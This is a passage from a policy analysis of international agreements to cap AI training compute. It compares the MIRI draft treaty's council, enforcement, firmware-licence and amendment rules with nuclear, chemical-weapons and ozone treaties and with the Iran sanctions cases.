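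The Director-General, whom the Council can recall, would serve a four-year term, renewable once. At the IAEA, the appointment requires a two-thirds vote of the Board and the approval of the General Conference. Such an official can be vulnerable to political pressure. In 2002 the OPCW's members dismissed its first Director-General, José Bustani, at the urging of the United States, and an international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. A Director-General who depended on two governments for a second term would have a strong reason to avoid offending either.

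The OPCW limits staff to seven years of service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. A compute inspectorate would find it harder than the OPCW does to replace people who leave, because AI companies pay much more. By their estimate, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. However, a tenure limit would help the inspectorate adapt, because people trained in outdated methods would eventually leave. The inspectorate could keep the limit for managers and drop it for technical specialists, whose skills take longest to replace.

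### Founding privileges

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how long a founding privilege can last. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Because India first tested a device in 1974, it can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, however many weapons it builds. The five may keep their weapons for the time being and do not have to accept comprehensive safeguards.

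A fixed date made sense because an open definition would have given a privileged status to every state that tested a bomb, which would have rewarded the behaviour the treaty was supposed to prevent. On the three-question test, this privilege looks only partly like lock-in, because few alternatives were feasible. But the five states still benefit from the rule and can block any amendment to it. The rule has also become harder to change with use, because more than 180 states have renounced nuclear weapons on the understanding that there would be five exceptions, and many of them would object to a sixth.

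Designers of a compute council would face a similar choice. Reserving seats for named countries is simple, but the list goes out of date when power shifts. Giving seats to the countries with the most computing capacity would keep up with such shifts, but it would reward governments for building the hardware that the agreement is meant to control. Ranking countries by their capacity on a past date would remove that reward, but the ranking would then stay fixed as power shifted.

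The MIRI draft allows the Council to grow, and its members may invite other states to debates. But both founders must consent to a new member, and a seat would not bring equal powers. Separate articles give the United States and China, by name, the power to approve training runs through their inspectors, interview researchers and receive all the inspectorate's information. A country that joined later would gain a veto over Council decisions, but American and Chinese inspectors would still approve training runs on its territory. These privileges would be easier for negotiators to overlook than the Council seats, and removing each one would require its own amendment.

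Scher and colleagues argue that going without such an authority would be worse than the authoritarian abuse it might invite. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They add that preventing this would give societies time to develop better institutions, and that multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency could limit abuse by the authority in the meantime.

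The reply assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon and concentrate power in this way. A reader who accepts this can still object that the reply compares the authority with having no agreement at all, when a negotiator needs to compare it with an authority designed differently. It also addresses a fear about individuals and companies, while much of the concern abroad would be about the governments of the United States and China. The two countries' present lead in AI, which the drafters cite in defence of the arrangement, justifies special powers at the start but not permanent ones. If the special powers expired after ten years unless the parties renewed them, the two countries would have to persuade the others to keep them.

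## Responding to violations

Suppose inspectors find that 2,000 registered chips are missing from a data centre. The chips may have failed, the operator may have sold them, or someone may be using them for a forbidden training run elsewhere. Inspectors can report the gap, but they usually have no authority to decide what it means or what should follow. The response normally has five steps: the state explains the anomaly, an official body decides whether the state broke the agreement, that body or another chooses a penalty, governments carry it out, and someone eventually restores the state's rights. If a state can block one step, the later steps may never happen.

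### Who decides and who can block

| Step | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical weapons | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | IAEA staff question the state, which can stall | A party questions another, which has 10 days to answer | A party questions another, which has 5 days to answer |
| Finding | IAEA Board, by majority vote | Member states, by two-thirds if they cannot agree | Executive Council, by consensus |
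| Penalty | Security Council, with nine votes and no veto | Member states can suspend rights and take grave cases to the UN | Executive Council, by consensus |
| Carrying it out | National governments, under a Security Council committee | The organisation itself, for suspended rights | National governments |
| Restoration | Security Council, where any permanent member can block it | Member states | Executive Council, presumably by consensus |

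Under the MIRI draft, a party with a concern notifies the suspected state, the Director-General and the Council. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unconvincing, the Council can order a challenge inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines, hoping that parties would wait for a ruling before acting alone. But they set no deadline for the Council, and the United States or China could block any Council finding against itself.

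Even if the Council decided at once, inspectors could wait six days, with five days for an explanation and 24 hours for access. In that time, 10,000 H100s could complete two training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each. With 1,000 H100s, a single run would take 29 days, so inspectors might arrive before it finished. The delay matters less at declared sites, because operators there must switch off any chips that inspectors cannot verify, whether or not anyone has found a violation.

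### Iran, from exposure to sanctions

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Building them in secret was not clearly a violation, because the rules then in force did not require Iran to describe a new plant until six months before bringing in nuclear material. Over the next year, however, inspectors learned that Iran had failed to report uranium imports and experiments going back more than a decade.

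The IAEA's Board waited until September 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance, mainly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and it had agreed to suspend enrichment. Iran resumed part of the suspended work in August 2005, and the Board reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council first ordered Iran to halt certain activities and cooperate with inspectors, then imposed sanctions when Iran did not comply.

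A second case arose from uranium traces at undeclared sites, which inspectors had been investigating since 2018. The Board made its finding on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

| Step | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the inquiry | 14 August 2002 | 2018 |
| Finding of non-compliance | 24 September 2005, after 1,137 days | 12 June 2025, after about seven years |
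| Report to the Security Council | 4 February 2006, after 133 days | 9 September 2026, after 454 days |
| First sanctions | 23 December 2006, after 322 days | None by this route |

The IAEA's Statute says the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board has some choice over when to do so. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) notes that the Board postponed its second report on Iran three times before approving it by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) calls new sanctions unlikely because either country can veto them in the Security Council.

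The first case took 1,592 days to go from exposure to sanctions. In that time, 10,000 H100s could have completed about 550 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, one after another. With 100,000 H100s, there would have been time for five runs of even 10²⁷ FLOP, each taking nine and a half months.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the IAEA, since Iran's plants took years to build and diplomats used part of that time to secure a pause in enrichment. Someone breaking a compute agreement would also need time to build a secret data centre, and a government that noticed the construction might have months to respond. But once the chips were running, a procedure this slow could stop only the very largest training runs, if any.

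### A penalty that returns by default

In 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with six powers and the European Union, under which the Security Council suspended its sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The negotiators therefore agreed that the old sanctions would return by default, an arrangement known as "snapback".

As the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* explains, a participant in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto continued relief and so restore the sanctions, whereas the veto ordinarily lets a member block sanctions.

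Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause in August 2025. The Council failed to adopt a resolution to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. The resolution containing the clause was due to end on 18 October, and the three governments would then have lost the power to trigger it. That deadline probably influenced their decision. An expiry date puts pressure on governments to use a penalty even when they would prefer to keep negotiating.

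Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are back. Russia argues that the three European governments lost the right to trigger the clause by violating the deal themselves. A similar dispute arose in 2020, when the United States tried to use snapback two years after leaving the deal and most of the Council held that it was no longer a participant. A compute agreement with such a clause would need to specify who can trigger it and how they could lose that right.

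The dispute affects enforcement because a Council committee supervises the sanctions and a panel of experts reports on evasion. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026), the committee still had no chair in September 2026 and could do no work. China and Russia had rejected eight candidates for the panel, and on 17 September they vetoed an extension of its mandate. Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the Western powers may set up their own monitoring team, as governments did for North Korea after a Russian veto in 2024.

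Snapback thus kept a veto from blocking the penalty, but a veto could still block the people who check whether governments apply it. Drafters of a compute agreement could avoid this by appointing the chair and experts in advance and guaranteeing their budget.

Neither the sanctions nor the second report has brought inspectors back to most of Iran's nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation after Israel and the United States bombed some of them in June 2025, and another war began on 28 February 2026. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes an IAEA report from November 2026. By then, inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Before the bombing, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which could be enough for up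 to ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors have not been able to verify what has happened to it.

The IAEA's Director General has proposed small technical steps towards access. Iran's ambassador told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", while Iran's president offered inspections as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Because sanctions and war overlapped, it is hard to tell how snapback alone affected Iran's willingness to admit inspectors.

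### Syria and powers added later

When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, the OPCW could investigate whether someone had used chemical weapons but had no mandate to identify the attacker. It later identified attackers jointly with the United Nations, until Russia vetoed a renewal of the joint investigation in November 2017. In June 2018 the convention's members voted by 82 to 24 to give the OPCW's own staff the power to name those responsible. The decision required two-thirds of the votes cast but no amendment to the convention. Russia, which had no veto over the decision, voted against it and still disputes its legality.

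In April 2020 the new investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. A year later the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. No member had received this penalty before, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

The suspension probably had little effect on President Assad's government, which could keep its weapons without a vote at the OPCW. Syria had declared 26 chemical weapons locations, and the OPCW has reason to believe that there were another 100. The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July 2026, after rebels had overthrown Assad and the new government had opened sites to inspectors. The decision had 67 co-sponsors, according to TASS's *OPCW reinstates Syria’s rights under Chemical Weapons Convention*, and nobody opposed it. The OPCW could at least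 reward the new government's cooperation, even though the suspension had not produced it.

The voting rule mattered more than the strength of the original powers. OPCW members filled a gap in the organization's enforcement powers within about seven months of the Russian veto. Under the MIRI rules, the United States or China could have blocked this even if every other party had wanted it.

### Penalties a compute agreement could use

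Data centres need a continuing supply of hardware and software, which gives the parties some penalties that the nuclear and chemical treaties lack. In rough order of severity, they could

- inspect the violator's data centres more often or post inspectors there permanently;
- close its accounts with foreign cloud companies;
- stop selling it AI chips and the equipment to make them;
- refuse to renew licences that its chips need in order to run;
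- impose general economic sanctions;
- sabotage, seize or destroy its hardware.

Closer inspection is the easiest of these responses to reverse, but it requires the violator to let inspectors in. A cloud company can close an account within hours, which is fast enough to interrupt most training runs. But this works only against governments and firms that rent computing power, and a government planning a violation would presumably use its own chips.

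Access to chips could also give countries a reason to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only countries complying with the safeguards of an international AI agency should be able to import the most advanced chips. Each government would similarly stop any company that refused oversight from accumulating enough chips for a frontier training run. Belfield thinks this could work because the supply chain is concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

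The bargain is attractive because countries would get something they want in return for compliance, and suppliers could withdraw it without military action. But withdrawing it would not affect chips already installed. A country with 100,000 H100s could be cut off from new chips and still complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. If the ceiling were 10²⁷ FLOP, a run of that size would take the same chips nine and a half months, and denying the country more chips would make a real difference. Chip sanctions would therefore be much better at protecting a high ceiling than MIRI's low one.

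Each use of a penalty that cuts off access would also make the next use less effective, the opposite of the usual increasing returns. Countries that lost access, or feared losing it, would have a stronger reason to build their own supply chains, as American export controls have already led China to do. Belfield acknowledges that the case for such institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or distributed training became practical.

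Much of the response would also depend on national regulators. Belfield's international agency would check national systems, but governments would still license, inspect and punish their own companies. The MIRI draft likewise leaves each party to penalise researchers who do forbidden work. A regulator might be reluctant to close a national champion's data centre, or might not know what its country's military was doing. The international body could publish a deadline for each national regulator to act, and treat a missed deadline as a violation by the state. It could then penalise the state for inaction without proving that the government had ordered the breach.

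### Firmware licences that lapse

Engineers could design chips to stop or slow down unless their firmware regularly received a new licence. The issuing authority could then penalise a violator by not renewing its licences. Like snapback, this makes the penalty the default, but it would work on chips already installed and would not need customs officers or banks to cooperate.

The licence period would have to be short. If an operator renewed the licences for 10,000 H100s and then started a forbidden run, a 30-day licence would let the chips reach about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. To stop the run before it reached the ceiling, the licences would have to expire in less than 2.9 days. Limiting the number of operations instead of days would not help much, because honest operators use up operations just as quickly.

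Frequent renewals would increase the harm from technical failures. If one renewal in a thousand failed by accident, a data centre on monthly licences would have about a 1 per cent chance of a wrongful shutdown each year. With renewals every three days, the chance would rise to 11 per cent. Operators could reduce this risk with a grace period, but it would also apply to violators.

This penalty also requires an early decision, since manufacturers would have to build the licence check into the chip. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to update the firmware of existing chips. An owner who did so could keep using an old chip without a licence, but a chip designed to need licences would stop working if its owner refused to renew them.

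If the United States and China both had to approve every license renewal, either could shut down the other's chips and everyone else's, so neither government is likely to accept that arrangement. If one approval were enough, each could protect itself and its allies, which would leave the two largest AI powers immune from enforcement. As a compromise, the two could jointly license chips in third countries while each controls its own. Both would still be immune, but the agreement would make that explicit.

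### Force and countries outside the agreement

The MIRI draft calls its strongest measures "Protective Actions". They include cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, parties should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A party that acts must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. The draft rules out regime change and annexation, and other parties promise not to retaliate.

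Any single party may act without permission, including by bombing a data centre, if it has "credible evidence" that someone is pursuing superintelligence or intends to do so imminently. The Council reviews the action afterwards, when the United States or China could block criticism of its own strike. The Council must be unanimous, however, to call for sanctions.

The draft widens this power by defining unauthorised AI development that exceeds the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that trained a model slightly over the limits could therefore meet the condition for an attack on its data centre. The requirement that force be necessary and proportionate should prevent such an attack, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether the requirement was met.

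Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves in any case, that a clear threat deters better than a vague one, and that explicit rules at least make limits possible. As precedents, they cite the Stuxnet computer virus that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the strikes on Iran in 2025. These cases show that states sometimes use force to stop weapons programmes, but also that verification can suffer when they do. Inspectors left Iraq just before the 1998 bombing and did not return for almost four years, and much of Iran has been closed to them since June 2025.

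Force might work better against data centres than against uranium, because a strike that destroyed the chips would stop the training. But the operator could already have copied the unfinished model to another site, and inspectors would then have to find it in a hostile country. The threat of force is most needed against the states most able to conceal a large project, but several of these have nuclear weapons, so the danger of escalation is also greatest there. A government that had promised not to retaliate would be unlikely to keep that promise after its data centre was bombed.

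The MIRI draft would deny AI chips, and the capacity to make them, to countries that have not joined the agreement. It would also allow force against them on the same terms as against parties. Scher and colleagues reason that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The world has tolerated a few states outside the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but the drafters consider a single failure with superintelligence comparable to a large nuclear war.

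The argument follows if one accepts that comparison, but under international law a treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it. The draft instead appeals to self-defence. The UN Charter recognises that right in the event of an armed attack, and many states reject the view that it allows preventive strikes. For a milder agreement, denying chips to non-parties would be easier to defend, since governments are generally free to refuse exports. Scher and colleagues would also offer security benefits and access to AI infrastructure to states that join, which a country without AI ambitions might find more persuasive than the threat.

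### The first case

The first violation of a compute agreement would probably be minor, perhaps a chip register submitted late or a training run slightly over the limit. The parties' response would still affect what everyone expected next time. If they ignored the violation, companies might treat the limit as approximate. If they imposed a severe penalty for an honest mistake, operators might hide the next one. In 1992, Romania itself reported its former regime's nuclear violation and was not punished, which suggests a better approach.

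Expectations of this kind can reinforce themselves. A company that expects no penalty has less reason to invest in compliance, so more companies break the rules, and penalties become harder to impose because so many companies would deserve them. This is an inference, and the Iranian case is a reason not to give precedent too much weight. The Board's first report led to sanctions within a year, but sanctions were still unlikely after the second. By then Russia and China had changed sides, and their votes mattered more than what the Council had done in 2006.

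The United States and China would be a special case from the start because each could veto a finding and neither depends on the other's approval for most of its computing power. Each country's strongest reason to comply would be the fear that the other would leave and resume the race. The prospect of the agreement collapsing may deter large violations, but collapse is too drastic to be a credible response to small ones. The two governments could agree in advance on modest penalties, such as extra inspections, that would apply to both without a vote.

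### Automatic or discretionary penalties

A discretionary penalty has to survive several decisions. Suppose a violator expects to be caught with a probability of 90 per cent. It then faces three votes, on the finding, the penalty and the supervision of the penalty, and expects to lose each with a probability of 70 per cent. The chance that it will suffer an effective penalty is

0.9 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.31.

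If the penalty depended on three council votes, the harm to the violator would have to exceed 3.2 times its expected gain, compared with 1.1 times if the penalty followed automatically from detection. These numbers are invented, and they treat the votes as independent, which they would not be. A state with a protector on the council might win all three votes, and then no penalty would be large enough to deter it. A state without a protector might lose them all. Automatic penalties therefore add the most credibility in cases involving protected states.

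Automatic penalties also do the most harm when the evidence is wrong. In the earlier example of monitoring software, 52 of 53 alarms were false. If each alarm stopped chip deliveries, the system would punish 52 innocent operators for every guilty one. A refused inspection or a missed deadline is a better trigger because there can be little dispute that it happened. It can still mislead, as when Iraq obstructed inspectors after suspending its weapons programmes. But a state penalised for refusing access can end the penalty by admitting inspectors, whereas it may be unable to prove that a sensor was wrong.

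Discretion lets officials consider such explanations and bargain, as the Europeans did with Iran before 2005. It can also make penalties easier to lift, if no single state can block the decision. Syria regained its rights soon after a new government began to cooperate. The Security Council would need a new resolution to end the sanctions that snapback restored, and the United States, Britain or France could veto it. Iran therefore cannot be confident that compliance would bring relief, which weakens its reason to comply.

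A compute agreement could combine the two approaches. If a country refused an inspection, chip deliveries to it would stop for 60 days without a vote. The ban would end early if the country let inspectors in, and it would continue past 60 days only if a majority of the council voted to extend it. A single ally on the council could not block the initial ban or veto an extension, and a mistaken ban would expire unless most members supported it.

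Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, one member could block the extension, so the negotiators would have to decide whether a deadlock ended the ban or continued it. That choice would be hard to change later, because any member that benefited from it could veto a change.

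## Amendment, review and withdrawal

If every government can veto changes to an agreement, none can weaken it alone, but any one of them can also block the others from fixing it. A rival has little reason to rely on a rule that the parties can easily change, but a rule they can hardly change goes out of date, as a fixed compute threshold would within a few years.

### Commitment and flexibility

Treaties are often meant to make commitments last, and *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (Haftel and Thompson, 2018) starts from the premise that this is their main purpose. A country that stops its largest training runs gives up something immediately in return for a promise about its rival's future conduct, and that promise is worth little if the rival's next government can drop it.

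In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2001) makes a case for flexibility. She models states that expect to gain from cooperating but can learn only by experience how the gains will be divided. The less certain they are at the start, the more they prefer a limited term followed by renegotiation. Noise, meaning changes in the outcome that the agreement did not cause, counts against renegotiation. A compute agreement would have plenty of it. If Chinese companies had gained on American ones three years after signature, the reason might be the ceiling, export controls or better engineering, and the two governments would probably disagree about which.

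In a later article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, she treats a limited term as insurance against events beyond the parties' control. In a random sample of agreements, states used limited terms more when uncertainty was high and less when such terms were burdensome. Her book *The Continent of International Law* reports that most agreements in a random sample have an end date, including just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of economic ones. A credible promise therefore does not have to be permanent. But states that let a trade agreement lapse can usually sign another on similar terms, whereas a state whose rival used a lapse to train a much stronger model might be unable to regain its former position.

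An end date can also make an agreement possible. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota, which also determined its votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while African countries, whose production was growing fast, wanted a more flexible system. A limited term followed by renegotiation settled the dispute. Countries with growing AI industries might accept American and Chinese control of a compute council more readily if the agreement also had a limited term and would then be renegotiated.

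### Procedures in existing treaties

| Procedure | Approval | When the change binds |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Majority of all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA Board | Once the same majority has ratified, and only for states that ratify |
| Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Majority of all parties at one conference | At once, for everyone |
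| Amendment of the Chemical Weapons Convention | Majority of all parties, with no vote against | For everyone, 30 days after all states that voted in favour have ratified |
| Change to the convention's lists of chemicals | Council recommendation, if no party objects within 90 days; otherwise the member states, by two-thirds if they cannot agree | For everyone, normally 180 days after notice of approval |
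| Adjustment of the Montreal Protocol on ozone | Consensus, or two-thirds of those voting, with majorities among both developed and developing countries | For everyone, six months after notice |
| Change to the annexes of the Additional Protocol | IAEA Board, on the advice of an expert group | Four months after the decision |

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it. More than thirty governments can each block an amendment, either by voting against it or by later declining to ratify it.

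Extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was much easier. The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted no end date, but Italy, West Germany and others refused to be bound permanently. The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. In 1995 the parties recorded that a majority favoured indefinite extension and adopted it without a vote. Sceptical governments got a stronger review process and a list of disarmament goals in return, but they gave up their main source of leverage, because the nuclear-weapon states would never need another renewal. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document.

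The chemical convention's lists stayed the same for more than twenty years. After the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of nerve agents to the most tightly controlled list. Russia objected and made its own proposal. In November 2019 the members adopted revised versions of both by consensus, and the additions took effect in June 2020, about twenty months after the first proposal. The convention excludes its rules on challenge inspections from the faster procedure, so those rules are harder to change than the lists.

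The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these examples. In 1987 its parties agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting gases by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. Both changes were adjustments, which no legislature had to ratify. Adding a new group of chemicals, however, requires an amendment. The parties agreed on one for refrigerant gases in 2016, but it binds only the countries that ratify it, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

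The procedure explains only part of this success. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, so some gained from earlier deadlines, while no large AI developer would obviously gain from a lower compute ceiling. A procedure can also achieve little by itself. The Additional Protocol's annexes list the nuclear equipment that states must report, and the Board can update them within months, but it appears never to have done so.

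### A treaty that cannot start and two that ended

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. All of them had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. After Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, 35 of the 44 had ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. The parties cannot use the treaty's amendment procedure to shorten the list, because it applies only once the treaty is in force.

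The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but a preparatory body already runs its monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. The entry rule has lasted because of a privilege granted at the founding, a veto for each of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty, rather than because of increasing returns.

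The INF Treaty had no end date, but its inspection rights expired in 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, it no longer had the right to inspect Russian missiles under the treaty. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left in August.

New START had a term of ten years and allowed a single extension of up to five. The United States and Russia extended it by the full five years in 2021, so it expired in February 2026. They had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, so no inspections took place for almost six of the treaty's fifteen years. There was an earlier gap after its predecessor, START I, expired in December 2009. Inspections did not resume until 2011, although both governments wanted a replacement and were negotiating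 one.

### How the compute drafts handle change

Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General can immediately change a compute threshold, the limit on cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The Council can amend the articles by consensus and convenes a review conference every three years.

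Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. But the rule also makes the thresholds harder to tighten, so a country that wants looser limits only has to wait.

Under the draft agreement, the technical body may let a project exceed the training ceiling if the Director-General considers it safe, and this exemption stands unless a Council member vetoes it. But an emergency cut in the ceiling ends after thirty days unless every Council member approves it. Inaction favours the looser rule in both cases, which is odd in an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence. The draft also leaves open whether the Director-General could issue the same emergency change again on the thirty-first day.

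*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a related version with a council of 15. The council spends up to 24 hours seeking consensus on an emergency change, then decides by a majority of those voting. The permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no vetoes. With all 15 members present, eight votes could lower the ceiling against the wishes of both the United States and China, and with the minimum attendance of ten, six would be enough. Neither country seems likely to accept that. The treaty's articles are much harder to change because every party has to accept an amendment, although silence for 90 days counts as acceptance if the council has recommended the amendment.

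An older draft, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), barely addresses the problem. It would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. Miotti recognises that better algorithms will make dangerous systems cheaper to build, and the parties would review the ceiling at least once a year. But the draft has no voting rule or amendment article, and it leaves adjustments to an agency that the parties would create later. Until then, ordinary treaty law would apply, so an amendment would bind only the states that accept it.

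The same draft would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it. This avoids the deadlock that has kept the test-ban treaty from entering into force, but the first two parties could be countries with no large data centres. For a compute ceiling, it would make more sense to require ratification only by the United States and China, since an agreement without either one would be of little use.

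### A tenfold cut under four procedures

Suppose tests show that 10²³ FLOP now produces models as capable as those that took 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement was signed. If efficiency triples each year, this would happen about two years after signature. The table shows how the necessary cut in the compute threshold would proceed under the MIRI procedure and three procedures borrowed from existing treaties.

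| Procedure | Who must agree | Time until it binds | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Most parties, including every founding power and council member, by vote and then by ratification | No limit, probably years | Any founding power or council member |
| List change, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention | The council, with no objection from any party; after an objection, two-thirds of those voting | About a year without an objection; twenty months for the 2019 additions | More than a third of those voting; one objector could delay it |
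| Adjustment, as in the Montreal Protocol | Two-thirds of those voting, with a majority in each group of countries | One year, or two if the proposal just misses a meeting | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group |
| MIRI draft | The Director-General for 30 days, then the United States and China | Immediately | Either country, after 30 days |

Each month of delay increases the cut required. If the change took twenty months and efficiency kept rising threefold a year, the ceiling would have to fall by a factor of

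10 × 3^(20/12) ≈ 62

by the time the change took effect. Whoever proposed the cut would therefore have to aim for the level needed on the day it began to bind. The MIRI procedure is by far the fastest, but only while Washington and Beijing agree.

If the parties lowered the limit on training compute, they would also have to lower the limit on cluster size and consolidate more chips, because sixteen H100s, which the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, could reach 10²³ FLOP in six months. The draft allows 120 days for the first consolidation of chips, so a 30-day emergency order would lapse long before the parties could carry it out.

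### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to put the numbers in a technical annex with its own procedure, as Scher and colleagues expect a real agreement to do. Meetings of the Antarctic Treaty parties, which decide by consensus, offer some indirect evidence. According to *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026), governments adopted a formal measure for 79.7 per cent of 276 revisions but only 37.8 per cent of 90 new proposals. Many of the revisions were probably routine, unlike a tenfold cut to a number in the annex. At the four latest meetings in the study, governments adopted only one of 13 new proposals. In the study's model, adding a party can also reduce the largest change that everyone will accept, which is a reason not to give each new member of a compute council a veto.

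Scheduled reviews help if they come early enough. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. A country six months behind that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later. The other country would have less time to respond, so deterring a secret project would take more intensive monitoring. The minimum is

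m = ξ / w,

where w is the response time in months and ξ measures the temptation to cheat. In Gan's example, ξ is 0.383 and neither country will pay for more than 0.0556 expected detections a month, because beyond that it would prefer to race. The response time therefore has to be at least

0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months,

and it falls below this after 18.9 months. The first review under the MIRI draft would take place after 36.

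Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, and they depend heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the limit to 31.8 months, while having compute double every three months instead of six moves it to 10.9. At the original monitoring cost, an agreement would not work if the follower had as much compute as the leader, because the follower would catch up too quickly. This suggests tying reviews to hardware instead of fixed dates, for example by holding one whenever the declared stock of chips has grown by half.

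A review still needs a decision, which a built-in schedule would avoid. Suppose the ceiling fell by a factor of f each year while efficiency rose by a factor of g. After t years the ceiling would allow models that originally needed

(g / f)ᵗ

times the permitted compute. With a threefold yearly cut and a sixfold gain, this is 8 after three years, compared with 216 under a fixed ceiling. If efficiency rose only 2.2-fold a year, the ceiling would become about two and a half times stricter than intended. A country that wanted a looser limit would then have to win a vote, as with the snapback of sanctions on Iran. The schedule would work only for a few years, however. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP that fell threefold a year would reach 10²² after 4.2 years, and sixteen unmonitored H100s can complete a run of that size in 18 days.

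An end date for the whole agreement is less selective. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This would let them sign without first defining safe AI development. Finke concedes that developers could spend the last months before a fixed expiry preparing for a burst of training, and that lobbyists could focus their efforts on that date. A bigger weakness is that a government eager to resume training above the limit could reject all conditions and extensions. If the limits instead continued until the parties agreed on conditions, that government would have to negotiate.

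The parties could also use different rules for tightening and loosening. A council majority could lower the ceiling by up to a factor of three each year, while raising it would take consensus. This suits a limit that loosens by itself, but governments would see that the ceiling would be hard to raise later and might insist on a higher one at the start. The consensus rule would also be a problem if AI turned out to be less dangerous than the drafters feared, because a country that was behind in AI could veto any increase to hold back its rivals. A mistaken cut would be easier to undo if each cut expired after two years unless a majority renewed it.

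A built-in schedule that a majority can suspend for a year at a time looks like the best of these options for a ceiling such as MIRI's. An annex and frequent reviews would probably be enough for a licensing threshold, where the more likely problem is too many small firms crossing it.

### The objection from national consent

Amendment procedures that don't require ratification allow the treaty's limits to change without the approval of national legislatures. If a parliament approves a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and an amendment later lowers it to 10²³, companies in that country could face penalties for training runs of a size that was legal when the parliament voted.

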